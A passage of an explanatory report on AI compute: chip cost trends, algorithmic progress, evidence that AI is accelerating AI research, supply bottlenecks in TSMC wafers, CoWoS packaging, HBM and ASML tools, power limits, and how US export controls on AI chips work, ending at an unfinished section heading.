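Chip speed at 16-bit precision, which matters most for AI, grew by about 62% a year. Prices rose by about 15% a year, so speed per dollar doubled roughly every two years. Epoch AI's recent estimate, based on what buyers actually spent on AI chips, is slightly faster, with performance per dollar growing 49% a year and doubling every 1.7 years. That growth was uneven, as performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

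Chipmakers sometimes claim much faster progress. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, describes the growth in peak speed across recent Nvidia chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that it compares 16-bit arithmetic on older chips with 4-bit arithmetic on newer ones. This nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Numbers with fewer bits are quicker to process but less precise, and designers can't keep halving the number of bits.

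Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Over the whole period, the number of operations a GPU could do in the time its memory delivered one byte doubled about every two and a half years. A buyer who looks only at peak speed will overestimate how much a new chip helps with memory-heavy work such as serving users. The most recent hardware may be an exception. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent estimate accounts for memory and communication between chips.

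### Getting more from the same chips

Developers also find ways to train equally good models with less compute, by designing better networks, choosing better training text, or adjusting the weights more efficiently. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues used results from more than 200 models published between 2012 and 2023 to estimate how quickly these methods improved. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

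Halving every eight months equals a 2.8-fold gain each year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in physical compute, that would give developers the equivalent of 14 times as much compute every year. Physical compute would account for about 60% of this growth on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues also concluded that added compute had contributed more to progress than better algorithms had. On these numbers, a developer whose chip supply stopped growing would still progress at roughly 40% of its former rate, provided it could keep finding algorithmic improvements.

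Hans Gundlach and colleagues cast doubt on that in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Halving every eight months for eleven years implies an efficiency gain of well over 10,000-fold. When they removed the main innovations from small models one at a time, they could account for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that other published innovations added less than another tenfold. Most of the missing gain came from the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. With this switch included, they could explain a gain of about 7,000-fold at the frontier.

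If this finding is right, many of the ideas that seem to substitute for chips help most at the companies that have the most chips. A developer with a small cluster could copy every published idea and still benefit far less than a developer with a large cluster. But the finding is mainly about one exceptional invention and doesn't show that future improvements will depend on scale in the same way.

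Some improvements also increase the demand for chips. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models that don't reason this way. Training compute grew fivefold a year both before and after, so the new method probably explains much of the faster pace. But a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning for each answer needs far more compute to run.

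### Whether researchers can replace compute

Someone has to find these improvements, and researchers usually need chips to test their ideas. If a company could make up for missing chips by hiring more researchers, or by using AI systems as researchers, a shortage would do limited damage. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. In a simple version, with compute K and research labour L equally important,

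research output = (½ × K^r + ½ × L^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is high, one input can easily replace the other. As σ approaches zero, output comes to depend only on the scarcer input. The table shows how output changes as labour increases from 1 while compute stays at 1.

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
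| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| close to 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A hundredfold increase in AI researchers would greatly speed up progress without any more chips if σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, is 2. If σ is 0.5, adding researchers without adding chips could at most double output, however many were added.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies, based on how their mix of researchers and compute changed as wages and compute prices changed. Its baseline model treats every unit of research compute as equally useful, and finds that compute and labour are strong substitutes. Its other model accounts for the increasing amount of compute needed each year to run experiments at the scale of the latest AI models. In this second model, σ is about zero, so extra researchers would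 achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

Whitfill and Wu had little data and had to construct their own figures for research compute and wages. More data of the same sort might not settle which model is right, because the two make different assumptions about how researchers learn. If small experiments reliably show what will work in a large AI model, the baseline model is closer to the truth. Gundlach and colleagues' results partly support both models. They found that the transformer's advantage was small in small models, which suggests that a researcher working only at that scale could have missed it. But they detected the pattern by running a series of fairly small experiments and extending the trend.

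AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research as a set of tasks that all have to be done, some of which only humans can do. In this model, better AI gets more research work from each chip and reduces the share of tasks that need a human. Since the tasks are complements, abundant AI labour helps little while humans remain the bottleneck. The model leaves out the compute that experiments use, so it may overstate the value of replacing humans.

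Forecasters often choose a middle value of σ. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, which corresponds to σ = 1. Under this formula, halving a company's research compute would slow its software progress by 27%, and the company would need 76% more research labour to compensate. The formula also matches a guess in a July note from the AI evaluation group METR (2026) that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for research as a whole to go twice as fast.

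### Evidence from AI doing AI research

By 2026 AI systems were doing enough research for evaluators to test some of this directly. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how efficiently a model uses experimental compute. They wrote eight open-ended research problems on subjects such as choosing training text and making models resist malicious prompts. The model being tested designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate AI agent, the same one in every test, wrote and ran the code on one H100. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of GPU time. They also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

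Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, reaching a given score 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts. If an expert needed the full 40 hours, the model would need about 17. The estimate is highly uncertain, with a range from 1.15 to 4.37 times. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

For a company short of chips, that would be almost as good as faster hardware. But Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, regardless of how much compute the models had used, and found no acceleration. These scores have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. Recent models therefore match an expert's result much sooner, but their final scores are improving at the same pace as before. The experiments were also tiny, since 40 hours on an H100 at 40% utilisation is about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or one six-millionth of the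 training run in the example. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems that give quick feedback on a single chip, and Whitfill and Wu's optimistic model is most likely to hold for problems of that kind.

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

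The size of the speed-up is quite uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster.

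Even if training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, the compute that researchers use for experiments may also have contributed to it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI lets researchers test more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for those tests. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and research compute doubles progress, and compute is responsible for 45% of the increase. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for research compute reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to less than half.

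The argument is plausible, but it depends on how much Anthropic's research compute grew. Epoch AI estimates that the company's total compute spending is increasing fourfold a year, so research compute could have grown substantially. But that total also includes final training runs and serving customers, and a rapid rise in customer demand could account for much of the increase.

Google's experience more directly supports the importance of chips. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI had automated parts of it. Gemini 4 Argon still scored above the company's earlier trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

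Six weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, gave AI more credit. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes an interview in which he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Both accounts could be true if AI's contribution grew during the autumn, or if AI helped with many steps without yet shortening the whole process. The October report is probably better evidence, because Google wrote it to assess risk, while Kavukcuoglu was talking to a newspaper about a series of new products.

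## What limits the production of AI chips

AI developers can only buy as many accelerators as manufacturers can finish. Each accelerator needs a set number of processor dies and memory stacks and a place on a packaging line, and extra supplies of one can't replace another. Output is therefore the lowest of three numbers:

- good dies ÷ dies per accelerator
- packaging wafers × accelerators per packaging wafer
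- memory stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator

In late 2026, TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML all had more demand than they could meet. Easing one shortage increases accelerator production only if the other inputs are available too.

### From wafers to accelerators

An accelerator like Nvidia's B200 has two dies of about 800 square millimetres each and eight stacks of HBM. This example assumes that each stack has 12 layers of memory chips. About 64 such dies fit on a wafer, and about 38 of them work at Epoch AI's estimated yield of 60%. One packaging wafer holds 16 accelerators. The table shows how many accelerators a designer could build from hypothetical monthly supplies, ignoring losses during packaging.

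| Input | Monthly supply | Accelerators it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | 30,000 | 570,000 |
| Packaging wafers | 40,000 | 640,000 |
| HBM stacks | 5 million | 625,000 |

Wafers are the limit here, so the designer finishes 570,000 accelerators. If memory deliveries then fall by 30%, to 3.5 million stacks, output drops to 437,500 accelerators. That leaves 265,000 good dies unused each month, and more wafers would only increase that surplus.

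The designer could instead use eight-layer stacks. The same memory chips would then make 5.25 million stacks, enough for about 656,000 accelerators, and wafers would again limit production. But each accelerator would have a third less memory, unless the memory maker could fit more data on each chip.

### How the shortage has moved since 2023

In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that AI customers were short of CoWoS packaging rather than chips. TSMC could meet about 80% of their needs, and he expected the shortage to last about 18 months. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) soon ran short as well. In May 2024 SK Hynix said it had sold all of its HBM for 2024 and nearly all for 2025.

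By November 2025, Microsoft had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power, according to its chief executive, Satya Nadella. Yet in January 2026, C.C. Wei of TSMC said cloud companies had told him that TSMC's chips were their bottleneck and that they had begun arranging power years earlier. Both accounts may be accurate, since some companies had secured far more power than others.

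Wafers and packaging remained in short supply through 2026. In July, Wei described TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September, TSMC was still short of 3 nanometre, 2 nanometre and CoWoS capacity (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

By October the tightest limit was probably memory. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), an account on Wallstreetcn of SK Hynix's call with investors, reports that some customers were moving from 12-layer to 8-layer HBM. SK Hynix said on the call that these customers wanted to build more accelerators from a limited supply. Press reports named Nvidia as one of them. A company would be unlikely to accept less memory in each product unless it had, or expected to have, enough dies and packaging to use the extra stacks.

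### Wafers and packaging

TSMC's decisions largely determine the supply of leading-edge wafers. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 68% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026). The 3 nanometre process accounted for 33% of wafer revenue and the new 2 nanometre process for 8%. But the main AI accelerators used only about a tenth of TSMC's advanced capacity in 2025.

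TSMC expects to double its 2 nanometre output in 2027. In October 2026, it announced another fab in Tainan for 3 nanometre chips, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. Its total capacity has historically grown by only about 5% to 9% a year. 张 cites an average analyst forecast that TSMC will spend $75 billion in 2027, up from at most $64 billion in 2026.

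Before building for AI customers, TSMC does its own checks on cloud companies' spending plans, finances, data-centre construction and power supply, and it sent a team to the United States to inspect progress. According to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, a Korean report on the October call, TSMC's estimate of demand still exceeded supply after these checks, and the company expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. In 郑's more cautious account, Wei says he can't tell whether the gap will widen or narrow, because customers keep raising their requests while TSMC expands.

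Packaging is quicker to expand. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarises a Taiwanese news report, puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. Nearly all of this goes into AI accelerators and other large data-centre processors. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive (Chen, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, 2026). Chip designers can also use outside packaging companies, such as Amkor, or Intel's competing technology.

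If TSMC's packaging capacity doubles in two years, it will grow about 41% a year. The total computing power of AI chips sold has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. To sustain that rate, designers would have to get 77% more computing power from each packaging wafer every year. The speed of Nvidia's chips has grown about 62% a year over the long run, and part of that came from larger chips, which take up more of the wafer. Growth in computing power will probably slow unless TSMC expands faster than that or other packagers supply the missing capacity.

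### Memory

HBM is made from DRAM, so memory makers have to divide their factories between memory for AI chips and memory for everything else. Micron said in 2024 that HBM needs about three times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM to hold the same amount of data. If a manufacturer moves 10% of its DRAM wafers to HBM, its output of ordinary DRAM falls by 10%, and the HBM it gains holds only about a third as much data as the lost DRAM.

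All three makers have reported strong demand. Samsung said in October 2025 that it had already found buyers for its planned 2026 HBM output. That December, Micron said it could supply only half to two-thirds of what several important customers wanted. SK Hynix said in October 2026 that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. Buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need, so the actual shortage may be smaller.

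Prices are harder to inflate, and they also point to a severe shortage. SK Hynix kept 80% of its revenue as operating profit in the third quarter of 2026. Buyers can afford to pay even more. Epoch AI estimates that the B200's memory costs about $400 a stack, but at the B200's selling price, a designer with dies waiting for memory could pay more than $3,000 a stack and still cover its production costs.

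New memory plants take longer to build than new packaging lines. SK Hynix approved its M15X plant in April 2024 and expects it to reach full capacity at the end of 2026. The company is bringing forward construction of further plants, but it expects demand to exceed supply until 2030, partly because more complex products take more work per wafer. Customers are more likely to sign long contracts if they believe this forecast, so an independent one would be better evidence.

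Competition could ease the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sooner. The investment firm Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판*).

### Lithography machines

Both TSMC and the memory makers need ASML's machines to expand. ASML now expects its planned output for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). ASML attributes the rising orders mainly to its customers' expectations about how much AI companies will invest and for how long. Some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030.

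ASML plans to increase its capacity for standard EUV machines and the most advanced DUV machines by 30% in 2027. It had been considering another 30% for 2028 and is now looking for ways to exceed that. *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the company can make both increases without new cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where it assembles the machines. JPMorgan says ASML is looking at making more than 110 EUV machines in 2028, according to Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates*.

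A shortage of new machines affects chip output slowly, because fabs keep using the ones they have for many years. If ASML delivered nothing in 2027, existing fabs would still produce about as many wafers as before, but new fabs would remain unfinished. Chipmakers can also get more from old machines by having them serviced and upgraded, work that earned ASML €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

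### Why suppliers expand cautiously

Memory makers have often built too much capacity. When prices are high, several companies build at once, the plants open together a few years later, and prices collapse. Because most of a fab's costs are fixed, its owner usually keeps producing even at very low prices, which prolongs the slump. Two large DRAM makers went bankrupt, Germany's Qimonda in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012. SK Hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023. It made a profit of 83 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, but a fab approved in that quarter will sell most of its chips in the 2030s.

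AI demand could also fall. Marciniak compares the current boom with the one in American telecommunications, where annual investment by listed companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion by 2002, even though internet use kept growing. Large, profitable companies fund much of today's AI investment, so they may be better able to survive a downturn than the indebted telecoms companies were. But that would not protect chipmakers if these companies stopped ordering chips.

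Shortages are also profitable for suppliers, who lose some sales but charge more for the rest. If they build too much, they have to pay for idle machines. The main thing that deters them from building too little is the fear of losing customers to a rival. Wei said in October that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others, and the company is discussing how to use capacity at Terafab, a chip factory project started by Tesla and SpaceX.

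SK Hynix plans to build the shells of new fabs early, open the cleanrooms in stages, and install equipment as demand develops. This lets the company prepare for growth without committing most of the money up front.

### Contracts and who gets the chips

Suppliers are more willing to add capacity when customers share the risk. SK Hynix has signed long-term contracts with 14 customers, including the largest cloud companies. The contracts usually last five years, allow prices to move within an agreed range, and require deposits or similar guarantees. Together, the contracts cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028.

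SK Hynix also says that its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029, but that includes demand it is still negotiating. In a slump, customers who haven't signed could decide not to buy. Those who have signed might rather lose their deposits than buy memory they couldn't use, so how well the contracts protect SK Hynix depends on the size of the deposits, which it hasn't disclosed.

These arrangements favour companies that can commit money years ahead. A cloud company can promise to buy memory through 2031 because it can use it for many products and customers. A start-up may not know whether it will still be in business then, so it usually has to rent computing power from a cloud company.

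TSMC's largest customers have a similar advantage. Chen reported in September that Nvidia and Apple still take most of TSMC's advanced wafer and packaging capacity, though Amazon has gained more 3 nanometre capacity for its own AI chips. The bank Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall (Yang 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). TSMC can also ration capacity by price, and is reportedly considering a 20% increase for CoWoS (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*).

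### The effect on phones and PCs

The market research company IDC estimated in December 2026 that AI orders and multi-year contracts together take about half of the world's capacity for DRAM and flash memory, which keeps data when a device is off. Phone and PC makers have to compete for the rest. The table combines IDC's forecasts from Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026), 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026) and Faisal's *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More* (2026). Figures marked "about" are calculated from IDC's percentages.

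| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped | about 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Average smartphone price | about $455 | about $585 | $682 |
| PCs shipped | about 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

The average phone price rises by half in two years partly because fewer cheap phones are sold, so the same phone won't necessarily cost half as much again. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, which is more than the fall in total phone shipments. Shipments of more expensive phones would rise slightly, partly because some models that used to cost less than $200 now cost more. IDC expects manufacturers to raise their prices by 10% to 30% in 2027.

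Buyers of the cheapest phones are therefore the most affected. IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall by only 2.8% in 2027, compared with 15.8% for Android phones. The slump will do little to ease the wafer shortage, because cheap phones seldom use leading-edge processors.

These forecasts change quickly. In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) predicted a larger fall for 2026 than the 14% IDC now expects. The forecast for cheap phones in 2027 has since fallen from 285 million to 180 million. IDC expects memory supply to start easing in the second half of 2028 at the earliest, while SK Hynix gives a date of 2030.

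### Chips or electricity through 2030

Data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, according to an International Energy Agency estimate that Marciniak cites. The agency expects their use to more than double by 2030. That would still be a small share of world supply, but the electricity has to be available where the data centres are.

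The planned growth in packaging could greatly increase demand for electricity. A B200 needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, networking and cooling. If TSMC used 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month entirely for accelerators of this kind, a year's output would need about 50 gigawatts. All the world's data centres used an average of about 47 gigawatts in 2024. The real figure will be lower because memory is short and some of the capacity goes to other processors, but by 2028 the same calculation gives 100 gigawatts for a year's output.

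AI companies can solve part of the power shortage with money. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year of electricity for the accelerator costs about $1,400, less than a twentieth of its purchase price. The companies can therefore outbid most other users, or pay for their own gas turbines next to the data centre. Power didn't seem to be holding back chip orders in late 2026, since TSMC's estimate of demand already accounts for power limits. SK Hynix expects the power that cloud companies have secured to more than double in 2027, although some of it may arrive late.

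But paying more doesn't always get a data centre connected to the grid. Utilities and regulators decide who can connect and on what terms, and high-voltage lines need permits and land as well as equipment. In west London, where the operator allocated connections in order of application, data centres contributed to a shortage so severe that some housing developers were told they might wait until 2037. Ireland now requires new data centres to provide enough generation or storage to match their maximum demand. In Virginia, according to a forecast for the state legislature, electricity demand could double within ten years if unconstrained, and meeting even half of that growth would be difficult.

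Chips look like a tighter limit than electricity worldwide until at least 2028. IDC doesn't expect the memory shortage to ease before then, and ASML expects to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028. Electricity is more likely to become the tighter limit in 2029 or 2030, especially if the new memory plants open on time and packaging capacity doubles as planned. Some companies will be limited by electricity earlier, as Microsoft was in 2025, because they have chips but lack the sites to run them.

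## How US export controls on chips and chipmaking tools work

If chips stay scarcer than electricity until at least 2028, a government that decides who can buy them has a good deal of influence over who builds large AI models. The United States has tried to use this influence against China since 2019, first by pressing for limits on chipmaking machines and later by restricting the chips themselves. An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending listed goods or technology abroad. Its strictness depends on which licences the government grants, so it isn't necessarily a ban.

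### The legal basis

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US government keep a list of controlled goods, software and technology. An exporter may need a licence to send a listed item out of the United States, to re-export it from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it within a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. The Act exempts BIS from the usual duty to propose a rule and take public comments first, so a new control can bind companies the day BIS publishes it. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

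An exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of product a code. Advanced AI chips are 3A090, computers containing them are 4A090, and most chipmaking machines are 3B001. The code and the destination determine whether the sale needs a licence. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, and the strictest chip rules apply to that group and to Macau. Each rule also sets how officials review applications. Under a "presumption of denial" they refuse nearly all of them, while under "case-by-case" review they consider each one individually.

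The controls also depend on the buyer. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence for items other buyers could import freely. It added the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2019 and SMIC, China's largest foundry, in 2020. A listed company can try to buy through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it soon suspended the change until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal.

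These powers would achieve little if they covered only goods made in America, because TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends them to goods made abroad with American technology. In its basic form, the rule applies US law to a foreign-made item if the item is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Since advanced fabs depend on American machines and most chip designers use American software, the rule can cover almost any advanced chip. Selling an H100 made in Taiwan to a Chinese company's office in Malaysia requires an American licence, even if the chip never enters the United States.

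BIS first used the rule on this scale in 2020, against Huawei. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders that May and stopped shipping to it in September. TSMC had little choice, because it couldn't run its fabs without American machines, parts and servicing.

### Measuring a chip's performance

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to all buyers in China, based on the chips' performance. BIS explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it did so because China wanted such chips to develop AI models that could improve weapons and surveillance. BIS rejected requests for a longer transition partly because a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

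The main measure of a chip in these rules is now total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip processes, and BIS uses the length that gives the highest TPP. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. Multiplying trillions of operations a second by bit length gives a TPP of about 15,800 in both cases, so a company can't change the result by quoting a faster speed at lower precision.

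The 2022 rule used the same multiplication but also considered link speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. A chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within about a month Nvidia announced the A800, which had the same processor but links of only 400 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence. Slower links make it harder to train one model on thousands of chips, but they don't reduce the arithmetic each chip can do.

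BIS dropped the link test in October 2023 to stop such workarounds. In its place it added performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

Only the chip area made with a fairly modern process, roughly 16 nanometre or finer, counts. The new rule created two levels of control for data-centre chips.

| Treatment | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 4,800 or more | any |
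| Licence | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Licence or advance notice to BIS | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Licence or advance notice to BIS | 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Without the density test, a designer could avoid the licence requirement by cutting an H100 into four chips with a TPP of about 3,960 each and selling them together. Each chip would be under the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be 19.4, so under the density test it would need a licence. The next table uses Nvidia's published speeds for 16-bit numbers.

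| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Link speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 |

The A800 failed the new test, so Nvidia had to stop selling it in China. Its replacement, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368, within 1.4% of the 2,400 limit. At 2,400, a chip with a die of 814 square millimetres has a density of 2.95, which puts it in the lower band of control. Just below 2,400, it falls outside both bands.

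The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. But the 2023 thresholds did not limit memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 about 4,000 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, compared with 3,350 for the H100. The rule therefore restricted training far more than the memory-heavy work of serving users.

The October 2023 rule also covered buyers outside China. It required a licence to ship chips anywhere to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS also began requiring licences for chips sent to many other countries, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia, mainly so that officials could see where chips went. Those applications had a presumption of approval.

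### Chipmaking tools and the need for allies

A country that can't buy advanced chips can try to make them, so the United States has also restricted chipmaking machines. It began with EUV lithography machines, whose sale to China it could not block by itself. In 2018 the Dutch government had licensed ASML to send one to China. American officials lobbied against the sale on security grounds, and the Dutch let the licence lapse in 2019. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

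Chinese fabs could still buy DUV machines, which can make 7 nanometre chips through multiple patterning. The October 2022 rules therefore restricted many other tools, mostly according to what the buyer's factory made. Exporters needed a licence to send equipment to Chinese fabs that produced logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or finer, DRAM at 18 nanometres or finer, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. BIS also barred Americans from supporting such fabs without a licence, which forced American engineers working there to stop.

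Controls by one country can hurt its own companies without stopping the buyer. If Lam Research can't sell a Chinese fab an etching machine, Tokyo Electron may sell it one. In comments on the 2022 rule, companies and a member of Congress warned that foreign products would replace American ones, and BIS replied that it shared the concern about acting alone. Lithography was the hardest case for the US to control alone, because the only makers of the most advanced DUV machines are the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Nikon.

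Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's newer immersion DUV machines that September. In October the United States claimed authority over exports of two slightly older ASML models to advanced Chinese fabs because the machines contained American parts. ASML makes its DUV light sources in San Diego. The Dutch government objected less to the restriction than to the United States deciding on Dutch exports, and in September 2024 the Dutch took over licensing of both models.

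This episode shows the value and limits of American legal reach. The United States could threaten to control a Dutch machine through its parts, but Dutch officials know ASML's customers, inspect its shipments and can prosecute it directly. Allied governments can also control what American law reaches less easily, such as spare parts made entirely in Europe and visits by Dutch engineers. Without some control on servicing, a ban on new machines affects only chipmakers' expansion, not their existing production.

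In December 2024, BIS added controls on two dozen more types of tool and put 140 more companies and organisations on the Entity List. New foreign direct product rules covered tools made abroad, but BIS exempted about 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, because it expected them to impose equivalent controls. The stated purpose was to limit China's ability to make advanced chips for weapons and military AI.

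The same rule required a licence for stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that deliver more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. This threshold covered all the HBM then in production. A stack of HBM3, the type in the H100, delivers about 819 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimetres, or more than 7 per square millimetre. The foreign direct product rule extended the restriction to HBM made by SK Hynix and Samsung. But memory packaged with a processor counted as part of that processor, so China could keep importing HBM inside the H20, while its chip designers needed licences to buy the same memory separately.

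### The AI Diffusion Rule

By early 2025 BIS required licences for exports to China, to Chinese companies abroad and to several dozen other countries. The outgoing Biden administration tried to replace these requirements with a single worldwide system. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, countries under arms embargoes still could not buy them, and about 120 others had national limits.

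The basic limit for each of these countries was 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, or half the number in the earlier example of a 100-day training run. American cloud companies could exceed the limit if they met security conditions and kept most of their computing power in the United States and allied countries. The official aim was to let AI spread to trusted users while keeping the largest training clusters under the control of the United States and its allies.

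The rule also restricted the unpublished weights of the most capable models. This gave BIS a way to deal with Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that BIS would have presumed that some cloud services for Chinese customers resulted in an unauthorised export of a controlled model.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, arguing that it burdened American companies and treated friendly countries as second-class. BIS issued three guidance documents at the same time, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). One concerned Huawei's Ascend AI chips. BIS described using them anywhere in the world as a violation of US export controls, because it presumed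 that Huawei had made them with American technology without the required licence, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). BIS softened the wording within days.

The Diffusion Rule remained law after the announcement, and for eighteen months exporters had to work out which parts of the older rules still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance on one of those parts. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that exporters still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign offices and subsidiaries, because that requirement dated from 2023, not from the Diffusion Rule.

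### Reversals on the H20 and H200

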